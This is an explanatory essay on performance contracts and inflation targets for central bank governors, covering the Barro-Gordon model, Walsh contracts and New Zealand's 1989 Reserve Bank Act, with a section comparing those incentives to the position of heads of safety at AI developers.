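# Performance contracts for central bank governors as a model for heads of AI safety

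## Why anyone would write a contract for a central bank governor

A central bank manages a country's money. Its governor, alone or with a committee, decides how fast the money supply grows or how much it costs to borrow, and over time those decisions largely determine inflation, the rate at which prices rise. A performance contract ties the governor's pay or job to a measured result, in practice inflation. New Zealand passed a law in 1989 under which a governor who missed an agreed inflation target could lose the job. Over the next few years, economists worked out what an ideal contract of this kind would look like.

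The idea came out of the high inflation of the 1970s. Inflation passed 20 percent in the United Kingdom and Japan and reached double digits in the United States, as Rogoff (2021) recalls in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*. It stayed high even though governments and central banks kept declaring that they would bring it down. According to the theory that took hold after 1977, even competent officials who want what the public wants can produce inflation that nobody wants.

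### Delegation, and promises that go bad

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. The agent may have different aims from the principal or know things the principal doesn't. A company's owners and its hired manager are the textbook example. In monetary policy, the public is the principal and the central bank is the agent. *Central Banking as a Political Principal-Agent Problem* (Fratianni, von Hagen and Waller, 1997) attributes the problem to the bank's ties to elected leaders, which can pull it away from society's interests.

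An ordinary contract might fix the problem of a governor whose aims differ from society's, but a problem remains even when the governor's aims are perfect. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) showed that a policymaker who picks the best action at every moment, by society's own standards, will generally not get the best result for society. This is because of time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce in advance is no longer the best one to follow once others have relied on it.

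Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will not put up dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would build somewhere else. But they know that once a few streets of houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the money, and a sensible government will do it. So they build on the flood plain, and the government then builds the levees. Patents have the same structure. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but a government that always did so would soon see few new inventions. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone would propose this for patents, yet the standard advice on inflation and unemployment took the same approach of choosing whatever looks best given the current situation.

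### The Barro-Gordon model

*A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) turned the inflation example into the model that most later work starts from. The original model uses unemployment, but a version in *Monetary Theory and Policy* (Walsh, 2017) uses output and is easier to follow. Walsh's version has two equations if we leave out random errors in the bank's control of inflation.

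output gap = a × (inflation − expected inflation) + e

loss = ½ × λ × (output gap − k)² + ½ × inflation²

The output gap is the percentage difference between the economy's output and its normal level. The first equation means that, apart from shocks (e) such as a drought or a jump in oil prices, output rises above normal only when inflation exceeds what people expected. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on a forecast of prices. If prices then rise faster than forecast, labour costs firms less in real terms than they expected, so they hire more. The number a measures how much each point of surprise inflation raises output.

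The second equation is the loss that society, and the central bank on its behalf, wants to keep small. Inflation adds to the loss, and increasingly so as it rises. The loss also grows when output differs from a level k percent above normal, and λ is the weight on that part. The problem arises only if k is positive, meaning that society or the bank wants output above normal. Barro and Gordon explain this by pointing to income taxes and unemployment benefits, which leave people working less than would be best for society. In Walsh's political reading, k stands for pressure on the bank from politicians who would like a boom before an election.

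People form their expectations and sign wage contracts, then the shock arrives, and the bank chooses inflation last. Take a = 1, λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and ignore shocks for now.

Suppose the bank has promised zero inflation and everybody believes it. Output sits at its normal level, 4 percent short of what society would like. A little inflation now costs almost nothing, because the cost is a square and starts from zero, while each point of it brings a gain of a × λ × k = 2 at the margin. So the bank inflates. Minimising the loss, with expectations already fixed, gives its best choice:

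inflation = (a² × λ × expected inflation + a × λ × k) ÷ (1 + a² × λ)

With these numbers, the bank picks an inflation rate of (expected inflation + 4) ÷ 3. If people expect zero, it picks 1.33 percent, and output rises 1.33 percent above normal. Things have improved by society's own measure, and nobody has behaved badly.

But people can work this out as well as the bank can. If they expect inflation of 1.33 percent, the bank's best choice is 1.78. If they expect 1.78, it is 1.93. This continues until the bank's best choice equals what people expect, which happens only when inflation is a × λ × k, or 2 percent. At that point, slightly more inflation would do as much harm as good, so the bank has no reason to choose a different rate. Because everyone expected 2 percent, it has no effect on output. Economists call these 2 percentage points the inflation bias.

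| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the bank breaks it | 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| The bank cannot break its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| The bank is free to choose and people know it | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

A companion paper, *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983), ranks the outcomes in this order and calls the gain from moving up from the second row to the first the "temptation". The first row can't last, since it requires fooling people over and over. But the bank is always tempted to try for it, so an economy with no way to bind the bank ends up in the third. The outcome is even worse if the bank cares more about jobs. When λ rises from 0.5 to 1, inflation settles at 4 percent and output doesn't change.

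Sources differ on how much real-world inflation this theory explains. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, credits it with explaining why so many countries were stuck with high inflation in the 1970s. Walsh is more careful and calls its success in explaining the historical record debatable. The case for a contract depends only on the theory's logic about incentives, which is hard to fault.

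### Three ways to bind a central bank

One answer is that a bank that plays this game every year has a reputation to protect. Barro and Gordon found that this helps only partly. In their example, fear of losing credibility keeps the outcome between the second and third rows, and closer to the third when the policymaker cares little about the future. Most later work therefore looked for a firmer constraint than reputation.

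Any remedy has to deal with shocks, so we need to put e back in. If a drought would knock 3 percent off output, a bank free to choose lets inflation run one point above its usual 2 percent, so that output falls only 2 percent below normal. Walsh shows that the best policy a bank could commit to responds to shocks in the same way and differs only in that inflation averages zero. The ideal remedy would therefore remove the usual 2 points of inflation and keep the response to shocks.

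The oldest proposal is a fixed rule, such as a set growth rate for the money supply. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposes a second option, which is appointing a governor who dislikes inflation more than society does, known as a conservative central banker, and letting that governor set policy without interference. A rule simple enough to write into law removes the bias but also prevents any response to the drought, so output falls by the full 3 percent. A conservative governor responds, but too weakly. If the governor's λ is 0.25 instead of society's 0.5, average inflation drops to 1 percent and the drought leaves output 2.4 percent below normal.

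Either may still be worthwhile. By Walsh's formula, and with the numbers above, a rule of zero inflation beats a free hand unless the standard deviation of the shocks is more than about 4.9 percent of output, which would mean a very volatile economy. The larger danger with a rule is probably a change that nobody foresaw. Rogoff's example is the economist Milton Friedman's proposal to write a constant growth rate of money into the US constitution, which would have gone wrong when new ways of paying made the demand for money unstable. Rogoff also found that the ideal conservative governor puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. There is some evidence of a trade-off in practice, too. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation but also tended to lose more output in recessions.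 They warn that a national dislike of inflation could explain both the low inflation and the independence.

The third remedy is a contract. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the governor as an agent whose rewards depend on realised inflation, and found that in the standard model a suitable contract removes the bias while keeping the best response to shocks. The governor needs no unusual preferences and stays free to act, but personally loses something for each point of inflation. By the end of that year, the press office of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis was telling journalists, in *Want Central Bankers to "Do the Right Thing"?* (1995), about performance contracts that would give central banks the proper financial incentives.

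An obvious objection to delegating the decision is that a government that can't keep its own promise of low inflation may not leave the governor alone either. Rogoff recalls referees raising this against his 1985 paper; they saw an independent central bank as a veil that the government could remove whenever it liked. Walsh (1995), in *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, answers that governments generally find it harder to change an institution than a policy, especially if they have to do so in public. Delegation therefore seems to work to the extent that it is hard to undo.

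### The same temptation at an AI developer

Companies that build the most capable AI models have made similar promises. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that lists the model capabilities the developer regards as dangerous, typically including help with cyberattacks or with making biological weapons, and the safeguards they require. Somebody has to oversee the tests, judge whether the safeguards are good enough, and tell the company's leadership whether it can go ahead. "Head of AI safety" means the person a developer makes answerable for judging whether its models are safe to build and release, whatever the job title.

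An AI developer can easily promise caution while the dangerous model is still years away, and the promise is useful because it reassures customers, recruits and legislators. Once the model is finished and a competitor is about to launch, waiting costs the developer money, and the people who relied on the promise have already acted on it. A developer that foresees this has a reason to give the decision to someone less tempted to release the model, much as a government has a reason to give control of interest rates to a central bank governor. Reputation may restrain the developer somewhat, but it will do so less if the developer's leaders think the next year or two will decide the race, because they are then in the position of Barro and Gordon's impatient policymaker.

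In the Barro-Gordon model, the bank and the public want the same thing, and surprise inflation, when it works, benefits everybody. But an AI developer that releases a system too early keeps the revenue, while much of the harm may fall on outsiders. The developer therefore has a conflict of interest as well as a time-inconsistency problem. This strengthens the case for delegating, but it also means that nobody can assume the company doing the delegating shares the public's preferences.

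*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) compares AI labs with central banks. A US president who controlled the Federal Reserve could overstimulate the economy before every election. For-cause removal, which allows the Fed's leaders to be dismissed only for listed reasons, helps prevent this. Caputo found no such protection at OpenAI. The chief executive appointed the members of the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities, and the board depended on that group for its information. In November 2023 the board, which was set up to guard OpenAI's mission, removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days he had returned and the board was being replaced.

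Caputo would insulate the head of safety through protection from removal, a say for the board in appointments, and funding that doesn't depend on the company's growth. This would help a head of safety who wants to say no, but it would do little about one who is careless or says yes too easily. Debelle and Fischer distinguish a central bank's freedom to choose its goals from its freedom to choose its methods. New Zealand's governor could choose the methods but not the goals, and answered for the result.

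Tying pay, tenure or removal to results in a similar way may be harder for a head of AI safety. A governor's result is a number that a statistics office publishes several times a year. A head of AI safety's job is to prevent failures that may be very rare, and when one happens, it may be hard to tell whether that person's judgement was to blame.

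## The inflation contract: a fixed penalty for each point of inflation

The inflation bias in the Barro-Gordon model is the same size in good years and bad. A bank with a free hand responds sensibly to a drought or a boom and then adds a × λ × k to inflation regardless, which came to 2 points with the numbers above. Walsh built his 1995 contract on this fact. The governor still cares about society's loss, but also receives a payment that depends on inflation:

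payment = t0 − (a × λ × k) × inflation

The fixed part, t0, is something like a salary, and the rest is a penalty. Economists call this a Walsh contract or a linear inflation contract, because the penalty rises by the same amount with each point of inflation. Here it rises by 2 per point, measured in the same units as society's loss, so a penalty of 2 bothers the governor as much as 2 extra units of loss to society would. Converting the penalty into dollars requires knowing how much the governor minds losing money.

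### Why a constant penalty is enough

As before, people form their expectations, the shock arrives, and the governor picks inflation last. With the penalty added, the governor's best choice is:

inflation = (a² × λ × expected inflation + a × λ × k − a × λ × e − penalty per point) ÷ (1 + a² × λ)

If the penalty per point equals a × λ × k, the two cancel, and with our numbers the governor picks (expected inflation − e) ÷ 3. If people expect 1 percent inflation in a year without shocks, the governor picks 0.33 percent. If they expect 0.33, the governor picks 0.11, and so on down to zero, the only expectation that comes true. At zero, society would still gain from slightly higher inflation at a rate of 2 per point, but the governor's penalty would rise at the same rate, so the governor has no reason to raise inflation.

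Suppose a drought would by itself cut output by 3 percent. Without a contract, people expect 2 percent inflation and the bank delivers 3. With the contract, people expect zero and the bank delivers 1. In both cases inflation is one point higher than people expected, and that surprise limits the fall in output to 2 percent. The contract lowers inflation by 2 points every year without changing how the bank responds to the drought.

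The table compares this governor with the conservative governor from Rogoff's proposal, whose λ is 0.25, and with one who cares only about inflation. The last column gives society's average loss if droughts and booms of 3 percent are equally likely.

| Governor | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation in the drought | Output gap in the drought | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares society's aims, no contract | 2 | 3 | −2 | 7.5 |
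| Conservative | 1 | 1.6 | −2.4 | 6.12 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |
| Shares society's aims, with the contract | 0 | 1 | −2 | 5.5 |

A governor who cares only about inflation also removes the bias, but does nothing to soften the drought's effect on output. The contract does better because its governor still cares about output. Walsh describes the penalty as a marginal adjustment to the bank's existing objectives. In his account, the bias arises because a bank with discretion systematically understates the harm of faster money growth. Expectations are already fixed when it decides, so it ignores the harm done when people come to expect inflation. The penalty corrects for this, much as a pollution tax makes a factory pay for smoke it would otherwise ignore.

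For this to work, the penalty has to be a fixed amount for each point of inflation. If it grew with the square of inflation, the governor would pay more for the second point than for the first, and would be too reluctant to allow inflation in a drought, when some is useful. A fixed penalty per point has the odd effect of paying the governor a bonus when prices fall. In a boom of 3 percent, the governor picks inflation of −1 and earns a bonus of 2 on top of the fixed payment. The governor doesn't push inflation lower for a larger bonus because the governor also cares about the losses from falling prices and lost output.

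The contract also requires very little information. Extra inflation is attractive partly because of the shock, e, and partly because of the wish for output above normal, k. The shock is a good reason to inflate. Only k causes the bias, and k is the same whether or not there is a drought. So whoever writes the contract only needs to know inflation at the end of the year. They needn't observe the drought, agree with the governor about its size or believe the governor's forecasts. Walsh found that this holds even when the central bank has private information.

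### When the penalty has to change

Walsh called it surprising that the contract's terms could stay the same in all circumstances, and he expected this to fail in more realistic settings. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini generalised his result in 1993. Their 2024 paper, *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited*, lets the normal level of output change, and lets people see the change before they sign wage contracts. If normal output falls by 2 percent and society's ambitions stay the same, k rises from 4 to 6. The inflation bias then rises from 2 points to 3, so the penalty must also rise to 3 per point. A governor who is still penalised only 2 per point would deliver 1 percent inflation on average.

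A contract could in principle make the penalty depend on the normal level of output. But that level has to be estimated with an economic model, and different models give different answers, so a governor and a finance minister could argue about it indefinitely. Persson and Tabellini show that if the contract can't mention the normal level, and if that level varies enough, the best available contract sets the penalty for an average year and adds a second penalty that grows with the square of inflation's distance from a target. This resembles the inflation targets that central banks have, but it brings back the problem with squared penalties. If the second penalty is as strong as society's own dislike of inflation, the leftover 1 percent of inflation in the bad years shrinks to 0.5 percent, but the governor answers the drought with only 0.6 points of inflation, and output falls by 2.4 percent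 instead of 2. The right strength for the second penalty depends on which kind of shock is more common.

Long slumps create a similar problem. The simple model treats each year separately, but people who lose their jobs in one year are often still out of work in the next. The temptation to inflate is therefore greater after a bad year, when output starts low, than after a good one. Lockwood (1996), in *State-contingent Inflation Contracts and Output Persistence*, showed that a linear contract can still achieve the ideal outcome, provided that its terms depend on the previous period's output. This is a milder complication than a moving normal level, because last year's output is published. A constant penalty removes the average bias but not the part that varies with the previous year's output.

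Persson and Tabellini's 2024 paper is mainly about a case where the governor loses control of the measure. Central banks fight a slump by cutting interest rates, but they can't cut them much below zero. Once rates are that low, the bank has little control over inflation, so their ideal contract suspends the penalty. The risk of getting stuck there also makes some inflation useful in ordinary times, because people who expect inflation are more willing to borrow and spend. In their rough calculation, if rates are stuck at zero a quarter of the time, the ideal penalty is zero when the inflation bias is about 0.6 points. If the bias is smaller, the contract should pay the governor for inflation.

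When interest rates are at zero, a central bank can still buy large amounts of bonds, but this may make a later financial crisis more likely. Persson and Tabellini suppose that the bank takes only part of that risk into account. Holding it to the same inflation target in every situation then makes things worse, because it buys too many bonds to hit the target. They would rather make the bank directly answerable for financial stability than adjust the inflation penalty to compensate.

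The contract also depends on the governor wanting what society wants. With the penalty of 2, a governor who cares only about inflation delivers −2 percent on average, instead of the zero they would have delivered without a contract. A governor who cares twice as much about output as society does, with a λ of 1, still produces 2 percent inflation under the contract. The penalty moves average inflation up or down by a fixed amount and can't correct the governor's judgement about how much output is worth. Walsh accepts that such a governor would need a more complicated contract.

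Walsh also warns against letting governors choose their own performance measure. Rogoff argued that society gains by appointing a governor more averse to inflation than it is. By the same reasoning, that governor would gain by handing the job to someone even more averse, and so on until the job goes to someone who puts no weight on unemployment. Letting governors choose their own measure has the same effect. Walsh thinks this might help explain why so many central bankers were asking for mandates that mentioned only inflation, in countries where the public clearly worried about jobs.

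### An inflation target that does the same work

Very few governments have fined a central banker for inflation, but many have set inflation targets. Svensson (1995), in *Optimal Inflation Targets, ‘Conservative’ Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, showed that in the simple model a target can produce exactly the same result as a fixed penalty if the government deliberately sets the target below the inflation rate it wants.

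Suppose society would like zero inflation and the government gives the bank a target of −2. The bank now minds the squared distance from −2, where society minds the squared distance from zero. Multiplying out the square gives:

½ × (inflation + 2)² = ½ × inflation² + 2 × inflation + 2

The right-hand side is the Walsh contract. It consists of society's own dislike of inflation, a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation, and a constant that doesn't affect the bank's choices. The bank aims for −2 percent but overshoots by 2 points because of its usual temptation to inflate, so inflation ends up at zero. If society wants 2 percent inflation, the bank's target should be zero.

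Svensson argued that targets look much easier to implement than contracts, and he seems to be right, since a target doesn't require tying anyone's pay to inflation. Oddly, though, the bank misses its target on average, and everybody has to regard this as success. The arrangement also works only if the bank cares about meeting the target. Chortareas and Miller (2006), in *The Walsh Contracts for Central Bankers Are Optimal After All!*, complain that writers on targets discuss a penalty for missing them without clearly explaining how anyone would impose it.

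The equivalence also fails if nobody knows exactly what the governor's preferences are. Beetsma and Jensen, in *Inflation Targets and Contracts with Uncertain Central Banker Preferences*, found that the contract then does strictly better than the target. This is because the contract's penalty is imposed from outside, while the target works through the governor's own dislike of inflation and weakens when that does. Suppose, in our example, that people expect zero inflation, there is no shock, and the new governor cares half as much about inflation as everyone thought. Under the contract, the penalty of 2 still cancels the temptation of 2, and the governor picks zero. Under the target, the governor minds missing −2 only half as much, so inflation is 1 percent. If the governor cares one and a half times as much as people thought, the contract again gives zero and the target gives −0.5.

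In this example the careless governor overshoots by more than the strict one undershoots. *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty*, a Bank of England working paper by Schaling, Hoeberichts and Eijffinger (1998), builds its analysis on this asymmetry. If people can't tell which governor they have, they expect inflation somewhat above zero, and the government has to set an even lower target to compensate. The best penalty in the contract doesn't depend on how uncertain people are. Beetsma and Jensen had found the reverse on both counts, but they modeled the uncertainty differently. Their governor gives more weight to output whenever inflation gets less, so the uncertainty has no effect on the average. Schaling and colleagues think their version fits the data better, because inflation tends to be higher where it is less predictable, but they also say the reversal shows how fragile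 these results are outside the core Barro-Gordon model. Both papers rank the contract above the target.

Neither tool fully solves the problem of a drought under a governor whose preferences are unknown. Under the contract, the governor who cares half as much about inflation responds to the 3 percent drought with 1.5 points of inflation, and the strict one with 0.75, while society would want 1. Schaling and colleagues therefore propose combining the contract with a somewhat conservative governor. Beetsma and Jensen find that combining a contract with a target works best among the simpler arrangements, but warn that the extra variability in the response to shocks could still outweigh all the gains from delegating.

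### Who enforces the contract?

The best-known objection to the whole approach came out in the same year as Walsh's paper. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) argued that contracts between governments and central banks don't remove the motive for breaking promises but "merely relocate it".

Once people expect zero inflation and have signed their wage contracts, inflation of 1.33 percent would cut society's loss from 4 to 2.67. The government shares society's aims, so it would welcome that inflation, but it is also supposed to dock the governor's pay for it. It could waive the penalty or quietly promise to compensate the governor. If people expect that, they will expect 2 percent inflation as well, and the economy will end up where it would have been without a contract.

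Walsh himself asks why a government that can't commit to low inflation could commit to a contract. He again answers that institutions are harder to change than policies. Amending a law may require a supermajority, and even just having to announce changes publicly makes a government hesitate. He also points out that a dismissal rule, under which a governor loses the job once inflation passes a stated limit, can mimic the contract. If other qualified people are available, a government loses little by dismissing a governor, even if it secretly welcomes the inflation.

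Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, disagree with McCallum, arguing that the political institutions of Western democracies slow down renegotiation, make it less rewarding or rule it out. They regard the European Central Bank as an example of delegation that a government can't easily reverse. al-Nowaihi, Levine and Mandilaras (2006), in *Central Bank Independence and the ‘Free Lunch Puzzle’*, side with McCallum. They expect that everyone concerned will sometimes prefer renegotiating the contract to enforcing it, and conclude that the contract isn't credible unless something else, such as an institution or a reputation, supports it.

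McCallum appears to be right about the logic. Nothing in the contract makes a government keep it, and Walsh's answer relies on facts about legislatures that are outside his model. But those facts matter, because a government can let inflation drift slightly higher without making a decision that anyone could point to, while forgiving a governor's penalty under a published agreement requires one. The contract therefore helps to the extent that waiving the penalty is conspicuous and embarrassing, which will differ from country to country.

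McCallum's other "fallacy" is the belief that central banks must suffer from an inflation bias. He argues that a bank can keep average inflation low and still respond to shocks without any device to bind it, because responding to shocks doesn't have to raise average inflation. A governor who understands the Barro-Gordon model knows that chasing extra output only leads to inflation, and could stop doing it. Whether governors do stop is an empirical question, but if they do, the contract corrects a bias they don't have.

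### The cost of the contract and the right to refuse it

In Walsh's model, the government doesn't care how much it pays the governor. Candel-Sánchez and Campoy-Miñarro (2004), in *Is the Walsh Contract Really Optimal?*, assumed that it does care and that the fixed payment is already set. They found that the government would then choose a penalty two-thirds the size of Walsh's. In our example, that penalty is 1.33 per point of inflation, and average inflation is 0.67 percent.

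The government has a reason to set the penalty rate slightly below 2, because it keeps the penalties. At the full rate of 2, average inflation is zero, so on average the government collects nothing. At a slightly lower rate, some inflation returns, and the government pays the governor less by the amount of the penalty. The first bit of inflation does hardly any harm, so the saving is worth having.

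Chortareas and Miller replied that a governor can turn the job down. The contract therefore has to leave the governor at least as well off as refusing it, a condition economists call the participation constraint. A governor who expects to pay penalties every year will ask for a higher salary to cover them, so the government hands back whatever it collects in penalties through the fixed payment, t0. Since the government then gains nothing from inflation, the full penalty of 2 is best again. They added that if the government could force the contract on someone, it would have no reason to stop at a lower penalty, because it could cut the fixed payment without limit.

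Chortareas and Miller's algebra is convincing, but their argument about actual governors is less so. They concede that in recent experience, at least in industrialised countries, no one has rejected the post because of its terms. People take it for the prestige and for the well-paid jobs that may follow. Chortareas and Miller infer that a governor who accepted for these reasons has no reason to respond to the contract. That doesn't follow, because such a governor still loses money for each point of inflation, and the penalty will have some effect if the governor cares about money at all. They are right, though, that prestige gives the government a lot of room to offer a bad contract and still fill the post.

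### Governors who don't mind the penalty

A more basic worry is that a governor may not care much about money. *Central Banker Contracts, Incomplete Information, and Monetary Policy Surprises* (Chortareas and Miller, 2002) models governors who differ in how heavily they weigh their own reward against the public's loss. The right penalty is then Walsh's penalty divided by the weight on the reward. If the governor counts a unit of pay as half a unit of public loss, the penalty has to be 4 per point. If the government wrongly assumes equal weights and sets it at 2, it has only half the intended effect on the governor, and once people have worked this out, inflation settles at 1 percent.

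No penalty is large enough to deter a governor who gives no weight to the reward, so the contract fails completely with the most public-spirited candidate. Suppose people take such a governor for an ordinary self-interested one and expect zero inflation. The governor ignores the penalty and picks 1.33 percent, because the extra output makes society better off that year. The next year, people know that the penalty doesn't deter this governor. Chortareas and Miller point out that a short-sighted governor of this kind has a reason to pose as selfish at first, since surprise inflation raises output only if people believe in the contract. They propose extending the contract over several periods, so that it discourages this governor from breaking it or from taking the job at all. But the longer contract needs rules that no governor can later persuade the government to drop.

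Persson and Tabellini accept that the standard model draws attention to material motives, which they think probably matter much less to expert policymakers than reputation. They interpret the penalty more broadly, to include public criticism after a careful outside review or a lower chance of reappointment. Sweden's parliament has commissioned four long-run evaluations of its central bank, mostly by well-known foreign economists, followed by public hearings. In Norway, an independent centre has reviewed monetary policy every year for more than two decades. The Bank of England has to explain in a public letter why inflation is off target when it misses by more than a percentage point.

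These procedures may well influence governors more than a pay cut would. But nobody can set the embarrassment they cause at 2 units per point of inflation. It is probably slight for small misses and severe for large ones, and it depends on whether critics accept the governor's excuses. The contract was attractive because it left the response to a drought exactly as it should be, and these procedures lose that property. But a reviewer, unlike a formula based on inflation alone, can take the drought into account.

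### What the result depends on

Inflation is unusually well suited to a contract because a statistics office outside the central bank publishes the figure several times a year, and anyone who buys groceries can roughly check it. Walsh insists that the target refer to a specific price index, because without one neither a mandate nor a duty to report does much for accountability. He contrasts this with the US Federal Reserve's former practice of announcing target ranges for several measures of money at once, which made its performance harder to judge.

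The contract can still work when the governor's control of inflation is imperfect. Chortareas and Miller's 2002 model includes random errors in the bank's control of inflation, and the best penalty is the same with them as without. Errors that are equally likely to be up or down raise the governor's pay as often as they lower it and leave the incentive unchanged, though they make the pay riskier. If inflation typically lands a point away from where the governor aimed, pay swings by 2 in either direction by chance. Frequent measurement reduces this risk. Over a five-year term with twenty quarterly readings, independent errors of that size mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the average is about 0.22 points. With a single reading it would be the full point, and with errors many times larger the governor's pay would be mostly luck.

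The penalty also has to keep growing as inflation rises. A governor with a fixed payment of 10 and nothing else to lose has lost all of it at 5 percent inflation, so further inflation brings no added penalty. Economists call this limited liability, meaning a person can't lose more than they own or are owed. It matters little when inflation stays near its target, because the penalties are small.

Walsh thinks the case for strong incentives is better over long periods than short ones. In the long run monetary policy affects little besides prices, so inflation is a fair measure of the governor's work. From one year to the next, monetary policy also affects jobs and output, which makes good performance harder to recognise, so he would use weaker incentives, perhaps with some limits on the bank's freedom.

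Put together, the contract needs the following:

- Someone other than the governor publishes the measure, often and in public, and the governor can't fake it or redefine it.
- The governor controls the measure, with errors that are modest and cancel out over a term in office.
- The temptation that the penalty has to offset is of known size, and either stays constant or varies with something both sides can verify.
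- The governor cares about whatever the measure leaves out, roughly as much as society does.
- The governor minds the penalty, and can afford to pay it over the range of outcomes that might occur.
- The government will impose the penalty even when it is privately pleased with what the governor did.

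## New Zealand's 1989 Act: one governor, a signed target and a power to dismiss

In December 1989, five years before Walsh published his contract, New Zealand's parliament passed a law that put the central bank governor's job at risk over inflation. The people behind it wanted to stop politicians from timing monetary policy around elections, not to work out the right size of penalty. They took much of their method from a reform of the civil service.

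### Muldoon-proofing

Until the 1980s the Reserve Bank of New Zealand gave advice and the minister of finance made the decisions. In the years before 1984 that minister was Sir Robert Muldoon, who was also prime minister. According to the magazine The Listener, he pressed the Bank for lower interest rates in election years, and inflation reached 18.4 percent in 1980. Don Brash, who became governor in 1988, remarks in his 1999 speech *Inflation targeting* that monetary policy followed a cycle that looked suspiciously like the three-year election cycle. He also points out that the country gained nothing from its inflation, which stayed above 10 percent for more than a decade while growth was the lowest in the OECD. In 1984 the fixed exchange rate collapsed in a currency crisis, just as a Labour government took office.

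Brash told Levy (1999), in *Interview with Donald Brash*, that the new finance minister, Roger Douglas, had asked officials for a way of "Muldoon-proofing" monetary policy. By 1985 Douglas had already told the Bank to aim only at price stability and to work out the mechanics itself, but the next minister could have withdrawn that instruction. Douglas was more worried about his successors than about his own government's future temptations, the problem described by the theory of time inconsistency.

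Insiders differ on how much the literature on time inconsistency shaped the Act. A 2018 speech from the Reserve Bank of New Zealand describes it as a heavy influence. In *Institutional frameworks for inflation targeting* (2000), Murray Sherwin, then the Bank's deputy governor, says that inflation targeting in New Zealand owed more to the "Harvard Business School" than to Chicago monetarists. They may both be right about different parts of the law. Economists made the case for an independent central bank, while the idea that one named person should answer for the result came from management theory.

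### Chief executives on contract

The management half came from the State Sector Act of 1988. Until then the heads of government departments had permanent appointments, which made it nearly impossible to remove a weak one. The new law put them on fixed terms, each with a performance agreement with the minister. They gained more freedom to run their departments and in return answered personally for what the departments delivered. Reddell (2015), a former head of the Bank's monetary policy unit, argues in *Time to reform the governance of the Reserve Bank* that the governor's position closely paralleled theirs.

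The reformers wanted chief executives to answer for "outputs" that an agency controls directly, such as hours of police traffic patrol, rather than "outcomes" that depend on much else, such as the crime rate. These roughly correspond to process measures (what somebody did) and outcome measures (what happened).

By that logic, the governor should have answered for something the Bank could control exactly. Some Treasury officials favoured a target for growth in the money base, roughly the cash in circulation plus banks' deposits at the central bank. Anyone could have checked whether the Bank had met it. But officials never found a stable relationship between the money base and inflation, so a governor might have met the target while prices rose quickly. In *Inflation targeting*, a 1999 speech reviewing ten years of the policy, Sherwin calls the solution a hybrid. The Bank would answer mainly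 for its judgements in pursuing price stability, and the governor's employment contract would state the inflation goal.

At that stage nobody expected the public to take much notice of the contract. That changed on 1 April 1988, when Douglas said in a television interview, without consulting officials, that policy would now aim for inflation of "around 0 or 0 to 1 percent" within a couple of years. Inflation had come down from the high teens, and he feared that people were getting used to 5 to 7 percent. The Bank raised the top of the range by a point, to 2 percent, to allow for bias in the price data, according to Marginal Revolution's *How New Zealand invented inflation targeting* (2025). Douglas later remembered it more simply, telling The Japan Times (2023) that he had just announced 2 percent "and it sort of stuck". Economic models therefore had very little to do with the most famous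 number in the governor's contract.

### How the Act worked

The bill passed without a dissenting vote, although Sherwin notes that both main parties struggled to reach that position and that Muldoon, who would certainly have opposed it, was in hospital. It took effect on 1 February 1990. Douglas had left the finance ministry by then, and his successor, David Caygill, saw the bill through.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* (1989) directs monetary policy at one objective, "achieving and maintaining stability in the general level of prices". The previous law, from 1964, had also listed growth, social welfare, production, trade and full employment. With so many goals, a minister could defend almost any decision, and nobody could have said whether a governor had failed. Ten of the 23 submissions to the parliamentary committee opposed having a single objective,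 mostly because the submitters wanted the law to mention jobs or output too.

The governor personally held all of the Bank's powers and could change policy without anyone's consent, including the board's. When Brash asked the minister why the law worked this way, the minister replied that the government couldn't fire the Bank, or realistically even the whole board, but "we sure as hell can fire you". Sherwin gives the same reason, saying that a single decision-maker leaves no doubt about who is responsible. He also warns that one person may be wrong or out of touch, that one line of thinking may dominate decisions, and that the public may come to feel that an unelected official has too much power.

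The governor served a five-year term and could be reappointed. Before each appointment or reappointment, the minister and the governor had to sign a policy targets agreement, which set the inflation target the governor would answer for. The minister had to publish the agreement and lay it before parliament. The minister and the governor could change it at any time, but only publicly. The government could also set price stability aside for up to 12 months at a time by publishing an order. Caygill told Brash that this openness mattered at least as much as the Bank's independence, because a government that wanted more inflation would have to say so.

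The board had almost no part in running the Bank. Its main task was to review the governor's performance on the minister's behalf, and it also nominated candidates for governor. The governor chaired the board, which Reddell calls an anomaly.

### The power to remove the governor

Under the old law, Reddell explains, a government could typically dismiss a governor only for serious personal failings, such as a criminal conviction or mental incapacity. This was for-cause removal with a short list of causes. The 1989 Act kept the list and added failure at the job to it. Removal works in three steps:

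1. The board keeps the governor's performance under constant review. If it concludes that the governor has done inadequately on the policy targets, it must tell the minister in writing, and it may recommend removal.
2. The minister decides whether to advise removal, and can do so "whether or not the Board has made a recommendation".
3. The governor-general, who represents the Crown and acts on ministers' advice, makes the formal order.

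The minister must be "satisfied" that at least one of nine grounds for dismissal applies. The law became famous for one of them, that the governor's performance "in ensuring that the Bank achieves the policy targets" has been "inadequate". Others include mismanaging the Bank's resources, obstructing the board, serious neglect of duty and holding an interest in a commercial bank.

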